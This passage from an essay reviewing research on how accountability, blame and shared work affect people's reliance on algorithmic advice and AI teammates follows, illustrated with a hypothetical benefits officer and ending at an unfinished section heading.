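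McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of cost mathematically. A decision-maker may treat the recommendation as the default and find it costly to deviate, like a judge who is reluctant to release a defendant with a high risk score. In the simpler formula used here, a fixed cost c for overriding the recommendation raises the threshold to (b_o + c) ÷ (b_o + b_f). If b_o and b_f are both 1 and c is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

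A fixed penalty for following the machine lowers the threshold instead, to 0.4 with the same numbers. People in Almog's experiments behaved as if they faced such a penalty, since being observed made them switch to the AI's answer less often. In the video-call experiment, this effect was stronger among minority participants, who may have worried more about confirming a low opinion of their ability. Monitoring how much staff rely on AI could therefore affect some of them much more than others.

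Kremer's participants answered to managers who favored the AI, and they relied on it more. Almog's freelancers had evaluators who marked people down for using it, and they relied on it less. Both results fit the prediction, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them is only suggestive. The freelancers also had to guess what their evaluators thought, and they might have guessed differently in an office where everyone uses AI all day.

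Almog mentions a real workplace where the audience, in this case managers, clearly approved of using an algorithm. In a study by Grimon and Mills, child protection workers made better decisions about whether to send an investigator to a family when an algorithm helped them. Their managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them to recognize information they had that the algorithm lacked. Almog suspects that this reduced the stigma of using it. The training could equally explain the success, because workers who know that the algorithm lacks the details of a phone call know when to override it.

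### Selling a house or applying for a loan

Aghazadeh and colleagues come closer to testing whether accountability changes reliance on machines and on people in the same way. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The others would report it on a business loan application, where a loan officer could question it. Participants then received advice from either a real estate agent or an algorithm, always 6% below their own estimate. Half the participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price.

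The average weight on advice was:

| Adviser and accuracy information | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, no accuracy rate | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Agent, 90% accurate | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, no accuracy rate | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, expecting questions from a loan officer made them rely much more on the algorithm but did not affect how much they relied on the agent. When they knew that the adviser was 90% accurate, expecting questions made them rely more on the agent and hardly affected how much they relied on the algorithm.

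Aghazadeh and colleagues expected loan applicants to penalize the algorithm more than the agent for the missing 10% of accuracy. The results only partly supported this. Among applicants, the accuracy rate helped the agent but not the algorithm. But applicants never relied on the algorithm less than people deciding whether to sell did, so any distrust this shows is mild.

The high figure of 0.72 for an algorithm with no accuracy rate needs a different explanation. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people who report a number to someone else want to look objective, and that such people consider algorithms objective. In a second experiment, they asked 101 people preparing a loan application to choose between the agent and the algorithm. Among those who were supposed to give an accurate estimate, 63% preferred the agent, while 54% of those who were supposed to give an objective one preferred the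 algorithm. Participants also thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

So people may lean towards a machine when their audience worries about favoritism, and towards a person when it worries about mistakes. The benefits officer's tribunal probably worries about both. If claimants often accuse officers of prejudice, she might follow the program to show that she treats everyone alike. But following it would be harder to defend if newspapers had just reported a series of errors by the program.

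These results are fairly weak evidence about accountability. Nobody in the main experiment was told that they would have to explain anything. Participants applying for a loan reported only slightly more concern about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 versus 3.44 on a 7-point scale). A loan application is also a legal document, so overstating a value on it is risky. Because the advice was always lower than participants' own estimates, some may have moved towards it out of caution.

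The statistics are not strong either. The key test was whether the effect of the accuracy rate depended on both the adviser and the kind of decision. Its one-sided p-value was 0.02, equivalent to about 0.04 two-sided, which is close to the usual limit of 0.05. On average across the accuracy conditions, the loan application raised the weight on the algorithm's advice from 0.59 to 0.71 and the weight on the agent's from 0.62 to 0.68. The difference between these increases was not significant, so accountability appears to have had much the same effect with both advisers when the accuracy rates are ignored.

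### Giving reasons for what nobody can inspect

Blame distorts decisions most when the officer can't find out whether the program is right. If it recommends refusing a claim because the claimant owns a house, she can check by comparing the dates of birth. p is then close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold leads her to the same decision. Participants in the 2000 flight experiment could make a check like this, but those in Almog's experiments could not.

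People also have less reason to check a machine's advice when their audience readily accepts "the system advised it" as an excuse. Suppose the program is wrong one time in ten, and the officer receives one unit of blame whenever she follows wrong advice. If she never checks, she receives 0.1 units on average each time she follows the program. If the supervisor accepts her excuse and gives her only a fifth of the blame, the average falls to 0.02, which may be too little to justify five minutes of checking.

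Some programs make recommendations that nobody in the office can check. For example, a program might give a claim a fraud score of 83 based on hundreds of details whose combined effect the officer handling it can't follow. She can repeat the score to a tribunal, but she can't explain why it is right. It is unclear what she could be answerable for, because it normally makes sense to ask people to justify a decision only if they know something about it and can change it.

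An obvious solution is to have the program explain its recommendations. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people who estimated prices with an AI's help. Some of them also saw which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were, other things equal, less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But these people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong answers. The researchers varied only the explanations, so the links between these attitudes and the errors are correlations. The pattern is still worrying, because an explanation meant to help the officer take charge of a decision may also make it easier for her to leave the decision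 to the program.

People don't always shift responsibility to the machine. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, choosing one of six actions in each. A support system that limited the available actions did not change how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was. The paper recommends designing oversight so that people have enough knowledge and enough influence on the outcome to be genuinely responsible for it.

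Audiences may assign blame even when those conditions are not met. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes it as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. The operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the people who built or bought the machine.

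A study described in ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* suggests that people may blame someone more for a machine's failure even if that person had only a little control. Participants read about a self-driving car that crashed. They condemned the person in the car more if it had a manual mode than if it didn't, and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the person. Although it may be fair to expect someone with a steering wheel to use it, the wheel isn't much use to a person who has two seconds to notice that something is wrong. An "override" button may be just as useless to an officer who has no way of judging a fraud score.

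One reply is that people can answer for their decision to rely on a machine even when they can't explain its output. A doctor can't reproduce the chemistry of a blood test, but can say why the test was suitable, how often it gives a false result and why this patient's result seemed plausible. Similarly, the officer could explain that the program's fraud scores had been reliable for claims like this one and that nothing in the file contradicted the score. The tribunal could criticize her for relying on the score if the claimant was self-employed and she knew that the program did badly with self-employed people.

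This reply seems right, but it only covers choices that the officer made. Suppose she has 450 minutes to decide 60 claims, and each takes five minutes without any checking. That leaves 150 minutes, enough for ten 15-minute checks. The supervisor can reasonably ask why the officer chose those ten claims to check, but not why the other 50 went unchecked, because the person who set the workload decided that. If the agency also requires officers to follow every score above 80, whoever wrote that rule should answer for relying on the program.

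### The duty to keep a human in charge

Laws and policies increasingly require a person to review what a machine recommends. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that the White House's policy framework for AI relies on this safeguard and that American states have begun adding it to their rules. States including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for AI in government with measures such as lists of the systems in use, assessments of their effects and human review.

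Spatola objects that such rules tend to require that a person be technically able to intervene, but not that the person have the time and knowledge to judge. Agencies usually buy these systems to save time, so they may cut the time spent on review. Review may also get worse over months of use, because in Spatola's experiments, people whose system gave them direct answers came to rely on it more and were then less able to notice even obvious errors. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced this reliance only under certain conditions, such as when reading the explanation was easier than doing the task without help.

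Reviewers may also treat a machine's mistakes differently from a person's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a human or an AI. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and the researchers measured how the experts revised it. If experts correct a harsh score less when they believe an AI gave it, a student would be better off if a human had made the same mistake, even though the law would probably count the experts' review as human oversight in either case.

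A legal right to override the program doesn't change how much blame the officer expects if she uses it. If her managers behave like those in Kremer's experiment, she might rarely override the program, and an inspector who looked only at the written procedure would find nothing wrong. Spatola proposes testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. The benefits office could do this by occasionally putting a wrong recommendation in the queue, stopping the decision before it reached a claimant, and counting how many officers caught the error.

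## Sharing a task with a machine instead of a person

When a program only advises a benefits officer, she makes every decision, so her supervisor knows whom to ask about a mistake. Responsibility is less clear if the program assesses income while she assesses the household, or if it processes each file before she does. A wrong decision could then come from either of them, and she may feel responsible for less of the checking. People often try less hard when they share work with other people. They might also try less hard when they share it with a machine, but not necessarily for the same reason.

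### Effort in human teams

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a group than one would alone. People clap more quietly and pull a rope less hard when others are doing it too. They also loaf at mental work. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

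Diffusion of responsibility is a feeling that may cause the behavior called loafing, but people can also loaf without it. An inspector could feel fully responsible for a check and still rush it because her partner rarely misses anything.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews the conditions that make loafing more likely. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate what each person contributed, when a partner does the task well, and when their work only duplicates someone else's. Loafing is closely connected with accountability because a supervisor can't ask a person to justify a contribution that nobody can identify.

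Loafing matters most where organizations rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose an inspector finds 70% of faults. If an equally good inspector checks the same items independently, both will miss a fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they should find 91%. But people who know that someone else is checking may check less. Cymek cites two studies in which people verified automated decisions, both set in a chemical plant. People in pairs verified fewer decisions than people working alone, and in one study a pair together did not verify a significantly larger share than one person alone.

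Cymek's experiments used images resembling mammograms, which participants searched either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they couldn't see the first inspectors' marks. When they could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so reduced effort doesn't always make a second check useless.

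Cymek describes an earlier study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reader was highly reliable. The officer is in much the same situation when a reliable program marks up her files before she sees them. She might therefore loaf even if she has never thought of the program as a colleague.

### The moral buffer

Cummings thought that people might shift responsibility onto a computer as if it were another member of the group. She linked this to what she called a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from the consequences of their actions. She focused mainly on weapons and medical systems, and described two ways a computer could create such a buffer.

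One way a machine can weaken a person's sense of accountability is by keeping the consequences out of sight. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, subjects believed they were giving another person electric shocks. When they could see that person, 70% refused to go on, compared with 35% when the person was somewhere else. Someone who redirects a missile from 1,000 miles away sees only a screen. Cummings also objected to a cheerful cartoon dog that offered help in a military planning program, because it could make planning an attack feel more like a game.

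Machines can also give people something else to hold responsible. Hospitals have used a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend using it only for consultation, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to treat its estimates as decisions and could then tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

Milgram's results support only the first of these mechanisms, which doesn't depend on sharing a task with a machine. An officer who never meets the claimants is distant from them whether a program or a colleague does the other half of the work. Cummings had little direct evidence for the second mechanism. Skitka's students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, which fits that mechanism, but they said so only after the flights.

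If Cummings is right about the second mechanism, that also weakens one of her recommendations. She suggested designing systems to need as few people as possible, so that each person has fewer others to share responsibility with. But if a computer counts as a member of the group, even a lone operator can share responsibility with it.

The officer could work less hard beside a program than beside a colleague, and yet feel more responsible for the result. Loafing may be easier because nobody has to worry about being unfair to a program. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often cooperate less with machine partners than with human ones, and feel less guilty about exploiting them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that people may delegate more readily to an AI because they have no relationship with it to protect. But people may find it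 hard to blame a program, because nobody can reprimand or fire it.

### A second person beside the aid

Having two people watch the aid might reduce automation bias. Skitka tested this in the experiment that compared different instructions for checking an aid, in which 96 students flew in pairs and 48 flew alone. In each pair, one student was the pilot, who tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

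Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found no significant difference between pairs and people flying alone in how often they missed events the aid had not announced or followed its wrong recommendations.

A rough calculation shows how much a second person could have helped. The average of 1.85 missed events out of six is about 31%. If each person missed events at that rate and two people watched independently, both would miss the same event about 9.5% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.57 events out of six on average.

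The calculation overestimates how well the pairs should have done, because the multiplication problems must have taken up some of the co-pilots' attention. The result also doesn't prove that anyone loafed. The students may have relied on each other or on the aid, or the co-pilots may have been busy. Skitka didn't measure how much each student looked at the gauges. A related NASA simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Cymek mentions two other aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

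This suggests that the benefits office could pay a second officer to review the program's recommendations and achieve very little. It might work better if each officer recorded a judgment without seeing the other's, since Cymek found no loafing among people who couldn't see their partner's marks.

### Working after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a machine. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected and marked for faults. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five faults in the last 80 had no mark.

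The images were blurred except in a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. The students who worked after the robot and those who worked alone uncovered about the same amount of each image and took about the same time. The two groups also reported similar effort and felt equally responsible for the task. But the students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked faults, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

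Cymek and colleagues think the students kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an agency can't rely on logs of opened documents to show that its officers are checking properly, because an officer might open every page without reading any of them carefully.

The evidence for this is not strong, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Social loafing is also only one possible explanation. Students who had seen 240 correctly marked images had good reason to think an unmarked board was fine, and they could have learned the same thing from ordinary software. Missing a fault because the robot didn't mark it is an omission error, whether or not the students thought of the robot as a teammate.

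Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) that compared human and robot partners. Participants filled gift bags with colored cotton balls, first on their own and then together with either a person or a robot. Neither kind of partner changed how many bags participants filled or how many mistakes they made. People working with the robot tended to report the least effort, but the task may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

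Some people do more when their partner is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants in teams with an AI operated their controls more often than participants in all-human teams, and their teams performed worse. They may have been compensating for what they saw as the AI's weaknesses. People also compensate for weak human partners, so this could be the same behavior.

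How a machine appears on the screen could matter too. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three interfaces for discussions between two people and an AI agent. Discussants with strong preferences reported less loafing with a "Roundtable" interface than with the other two, while those with more flexible preferences showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence because it relies on self-reports and the overall effect was barely significant.

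### The simulated hospital

None of these experiments varied whether people expected to justify themselves. Wilkins varied this in an experiment that León, Chiou and Wilkins also published as a journal article in 2021. Participants, mostly students of about 21, spent 16 minutes running a simulated hospital while a computer agent ran another. Treating a patient occupied a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon for 45 or 60 seconds, and earned the hospital one point. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which followed a "tit-for-tat" rule and shared about as much as they did. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and they switched every four minutes.

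Half of the participants read in their training slides that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards to have them justify their strategies. The other half learned that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting data. An unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. Wilkins excluded one participant because of a technical fault, which left 20 in each group. The averages were:

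| | Expected an interview | Believed nobody was recording data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shared with the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

All the differences were significant except the one in the total. Accountable participants treated about three fewer of their own patients, and the agent treated nearly five more. The total rose by 1.75 patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about two fewer to five more. Accountability clearly changed how people divided the staff, but its effect on the total is uncertain.

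Wilkins had expected accountable participants to do better in both hospitals, and concluded that they cared more about the system as a whole. This is plausible, because the stated aim was to treat as many patients as possible. Someone preparing to defend her strategy may think about the joint total, when she might otherwise just try to raise the score on her own side of the screen. The agent returned favors, but self-interest doesn't explain the extra sharing well, because participants who shared more ended up with fewer points.

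But participants may also have guessed that an expert would approve of cooperation, and conformed. Lending staff is easy to defend. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from more careful thinking about both hospitals. Wilkins could have gathered some evidence on this by asking participants what they thought the expert wanted to hear.

The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members expected no interview, but they also believed that their results would disappear, and perhaps that the session no longer mattered. They were still trying, since they treated more patients in their own hospital than the accountable group did. But knowing that someone was recording the game might have been enough to make people share more. A third group, with recording but no interview, could have tested this.

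Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room, so the researcher pretended to be an assistant who knew little about the study. The result suggests that it does, but participants still expected to meet an expert, so authority may have influenced them anyway.

The accountable group may not have felt more accountable than the other group. Wilkins asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected the interview averaged 5.55 and the others 5.95, a difference in the wrong direction that could easily be due to chance. The question probably measured confidence instead of accountability. A student about to face an expert may feel badly prepared because she takes the interview seriously, while a student who expects no interview can easily feel prepared when there is no record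 to prove her wrong. A better check would have been to ask participants how likely they thought it was that someone would question them.

The main problem in judging transfer is that no participant shared staff with a human. If a person had run the other hospital, accountability might have increased sharing by more, because leaving a person short of nurses seems rude. Or it might have increased sharing by less, if people already share generously with each other without being held accountable. The experiment also doesn't show whether accountability prevents loafing. It measured how people divided resources, and the two groups reported similar effort.

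### An AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, did include a human in the machine's place. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organization already listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

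Managers had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained errors. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on the department's organization chart. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

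The main measure of performance, called F1, combines the share of a manager's flags that were real errors (precision) with the share of all errors that the manager caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A manager who flags ten passages as errors and is correct on seven has a precision of 0.7. If the documents contain 20 errors, recall is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35, and F1 is 0.49 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.47, which is close to the average in the experiment.

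In the whole sample, who had supposedly written the drafts made almost no difference. F1 averaged 0.481 for the AI tool, and the estimates for the AI employee and the human employee were within 0.003 of that. Managers could also ask for another review, which gained them lottery tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors but lost them tickets if they had caught more. About 46% asked for another review of the AI tool's drafts, and the figures for the two employees' drafts were not significantly different.

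Wiles and colleagues also asked managers whom they held accountable for the documents, and had them divide 100 points. In the terms used here, this is closer to responsibility, because managers were not saying who would have to justify anything. Adding the estimated effects to the average for the AI tool gives these figures for the whole sample:

| Points given to | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
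|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 59.2 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| The team | 21.2 | 18.7 | 33.5 |
| The AI system | 13.7 | 16.8 | 0.1 |
| Leadership | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Managers took slightly less responsibility for a human employee's drafts than for an AI's, but none of the differences in the top row is significant. When the writer was human, most of the points that would have gone to the AI went to the team, which presumably included Alex. This is fairly good evidence that managers treat a machine's draft much as they treat a subordinate's, at least in a single 20-minute session.

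The results were different among managers whose organization charts already listed AI agents. When these managers believed that an AI employee had written the drafts, their F1 was 0.07 lower than when they believed an AI tool had, a drop of about 16%. They asked for another review about 72% of the time instead of 50%. They also gave themselves about 9 fewer points of responsibility and the AI about 8 more. In an interview, one manager said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology," which is very close to what Cummings feared.

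In this subgroup, the estimates for drafts by the human employee were in the opposite direction. F1 was 0.05 higher than for the AI tool, and requests for review were 14 points lower. Managers also took about 6 points more responsibility for a human employee's work than for a tool's. So they seem to have passed on responsibility and done a worse job of checking only when the employee was an AI.

This result is uncertain for several reasons. If 23% of the managers in the experiment belonged to the subgroup, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each kind of writer. The subgroup's shift in responsibility differed from that of other managers only at the 10% significance level, although the differences in checking and requests for review were clearer. Organizations that put AI agents on their charts are also larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found no similar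 pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or daily use of AI, but some other difference could explain the result.

The separate test against the human employee adds less than it seems to. It uses the same statistical model as the comparison with the AI tool, with a different baseline, so the key estimates are identical. The model assumes that working in an organization with listed agents affects managers' review of a tool's drafts and a human's drafts equally, so it compares the AI employee with the other two combined, not with the human employee alone.

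In this subgroup, calling the AI an employee made managers' requests for another review match their performance better. Managers who had missed most of the errors were right to want someone else to look, so they were not necessarily avoiding responsibility by asking. But if the next reviewer also relies on someone else having checked, the organization has the problem that Skitka found in two-person crews.

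### Who takes the blame for a shared mistake

While Wiles and colleagues asked about work that managers had just reviewed, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about mistakes that had already caused trouble. In four studies with a total of 1,801 people, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake but did not identify which member had caused it.

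Participants divided responsibility on a scale where 100 put all of it on one particular human in the team and 0 put all of it on the partner. Sometimes they imagined being that human, and sometimes they judged someone else:

| Whom participants judged, and the mistake | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, discriminatory lending (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Themselves, loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
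| Themselves, discriminatory lending (last study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Someone else, discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |

In every case, the human received 7 to 11 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The result was similar when the team had falsified clients' financial information. People therefore seem to assign a machine some of the responsibility, but less than they would assign a colleague, much as they did in the experiment on selfish behavior.

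Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free than a person to choose what it does. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect, while the partner's perceived ability to think and feel did not explain it. This evidence is correlational because the researchers varied the partner but not its autonomy. If they are right, people would place more of the blame on an AI agent that had more freedom to act.

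The scale may have exaggerated the effect. Participants could assign responsibility only to the two team members, not to the bank that bought the AI or the company that built it, so anyone who thought it absurd to blame software had to blame the person. The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In the first study, ratings were much more spread out when the partner was an AI, so some participants probably took nearly all the responsibility and others hardly any.

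Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, while the finding that some managers shifted responsibility to an AI employee came from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool, so the two results may not conflict. People may take the most responsibility when they use a tool, less when they work with an AI teammate, and least when they work with another person. The averages for the whole sample of managers fall in this order, although the differences are small enough to be chance. This can't be the full explanation, because the managers who shifted responsibility to the AI employee took more responsibility when the employee was human than when it was an AI. Perhaps these managers were used to AI agents with more freedom to act, but neither group of researchers tested this.

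Together, the loan studies and the work on effort make it doubtful that diffusion of responsibility generally explains why people are careless when working with machines, although it could explain the results for those managers. The students who worked after the robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but still missed more faults. If they were less attentive because the robot had been right 240 times in a row, their behavior resembled loafing between people but had a different cause. In that case, reminding the officer that she is responsible for what she and the program decide would do little, because she already believes it. Making her own contribution identifiable, which reduces loafing between people, might help more. None of these experiments tested whether that also works when the partner is a machine.

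Nyilasy and colleagues found one pattern that seems to carry over to machine partners. In the last study, participants who judged someone else put more responsibility on that person than participants who imagined being in the same position put on themselves. The gap was 9.8 points with a human partner and 8.5 with an AI, and the difference between the two gaps was not significant. The officer may therefore expect less blame for a shared mistake than her supervisor will give her, whether her partner is a person or a machine. That expectation would weaken accountability before any mistake occurs.

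## Answering to a machine instead of a person

So far the benefits officer has answered to people, whether a program advised her or shared her work. Now suppose she writes down her reasons for every decision and a program grades them, but no person ever sees the grade. She may write as carefully for the program as she would for her supervisor, or she may treat the writing as routine paperwork.

### What an audience supplies

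The experiments on people answering to people suggest that an audience can give approval that people want, understand their reasons well enough to find fault with bad ones, and reward or punish them. The experiments also suggest that people can often guess the audience's view.

Different effects of accountability have different requirements. To move towards an audience's view, people need to know or guess that view and have a reason to please the audience, such as approval or a reward. The audience doesn't have to understand anything. But people will think harder in expectation of objections only if they believe the audience could recognize a bad reason. A machine could therefore make people conform without making them think more carefully.

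The benefits office might use any of three machines. An alarm log records each time the officer dismisses a warning. A scoring algorithm grades her written reasons out of 100. A conversational AI asks why she believed the rent record over the claimant's letter, and follows up on her answer.

| | Alarm log | Scoring algorithm | Conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that people want | No | Probably only for what a good grade brings | Uncertain |
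| Understanding of reasons | No | Little, if it only measures features of the text | Enough to question a weak argument |
| Power to reward or punish | Only if someone acts on the log | Yes, if the agency links grades to pay | Yes, on the same condition |
| A view that can be guessed | Only the rule for what it records | Yes, though the guess may be wrong | Yes, though the guess may be wrong |

The alarm log is barely an audience. It can make the officer careful only if she expects somebody to act on it, and then that person is her audience. The scoring algorithm is a better candidate because she can form a theory of what earns a high grade. But if she thinks it only checks for certain phrases, she has no reason to worry about whether her argument is sound. The conversational AI could tell her that her argument is unsound, so it could make her prepare as she would for a well-informed supervisor,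 provided she minds a machine finding her mistakes.

### Politeness towards computers

The case that people do care how a machine responds to them began with research by Clifford Nass and others at Stanford, known as "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it, such as being polite to them and returning their favors.

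In a well-known experiment from 1994, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People usually rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. The students did the same with the computer, rating it 5.6 on average when they answered on it and 4.5 when they answered on the other machine. They later denied being polite, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of how people relate to health apps.

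That comparison had only ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, following the original scripts closely. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups, and the effect size (Cohen's d) was −0.03. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

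Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially while it is new to them and stop once they are used to it. Less direct attempts to repeat the early findings have had mixed results, and the successes tend to involve technology that was new at the time. Another possible explanation is that participants assumed the two computers shared data, and so were polite on both. The ratings in both groups were close to those of the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation, although students tested almost 30 years apart are hard to compare.

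If novelty is the explanation, an officer might treat a conversational AI as an audience in its first month but only as equipment a year later. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier study of chatbots that write in a human style, provides a hint of this. The style still made people feel more as if someone was there, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study.

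Being polite to a computer is also not quite the same as feeling accountable to it, since a student who is polite to a computer may not care how it evaluates her. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) point out in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* that many of these studies had no human comparison group. Those studies therefore can't show that people respond to a machine as strongly as to a person.

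Aharoni and Fridlund made that comparison in a mock job interview with 40 students. Everyone heard the same recorded, distorted voice, but half believed it belonged to a person and half to a computer program. On average, students smiled on 13% of the questions with the supposed person and 8% with the supposed computer, and they filled silences on 47% and 28% of the questions, respectively. Based on the reported averages and spreads, these differences are about 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations. Yet the two groups rated the interviewer similarly and reported similar emotions.

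The students seem to have taken the computer seriously as an interviewer but made less effort to please it. The evidence is thin, since Aharoni and Fridlund could analyze only two of the seven behaviors they had counted. But even with a much more capable machine, people respond differently when they believe they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in text conversations with responses from either a person or a language model. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than people did, but only when participants had been told it was human.

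### Lying to a machine

People should be reluctant to tell an obvious lie to a listener whose opinion of them they care about. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used this idea to compare reporting to a person with reporting to a machine. They asked 468 students in Zurich to flip a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2, for each success reported. Nobody could check the reports. Some students reported to an experimenter in a voice call or a text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

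Honest students would report successes about half of the time. If students turn a share m of their failures into successes, the share of successes they report is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so the cheating rate is

m = 2p − 1

In the first round of the experiment, students who used the form reported 62% successes, which gives a cheating rate of 24%. Over both rounds, the rates were:

| How students reported | Number of students | Estimated cheating rate |
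|---|---|---|
| Call with a person | 152 | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
| Call with an automated voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

Cheating was about three times as common with the form as in a call with a person, and a human voice did little to reduce it if no human was listening. Students who reported to a machine were also more willing to look suspicious. About 21% of them claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8% of those reporting to a person. Honest reporting would produce 5.5%. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined taking part. They expected to care much less about the impression they made on the experimenter if they called the automated system, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

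Maréchal and colleagues had told the students that nobody would question their reports, so this experiment isolates the wish for approval well but doesn't test accountability itself. Having to give a machine reasons for their reports might have affected the students more.

In a second experiment, 380 other students chose between the call and the form. Those who had claimed more successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points for each extra success. If the benefits office let officers choose whether to explain a decision to the supervisor or to a program, those with something to hide might prefer the program.

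A machine audience can still reduce cheating. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signaled awareness of the situation than when alone. Maréchal and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a humanlike robot reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. People may feel less alone with a robot in the room than with a recorded voice on the phone.

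### A machine that can punish

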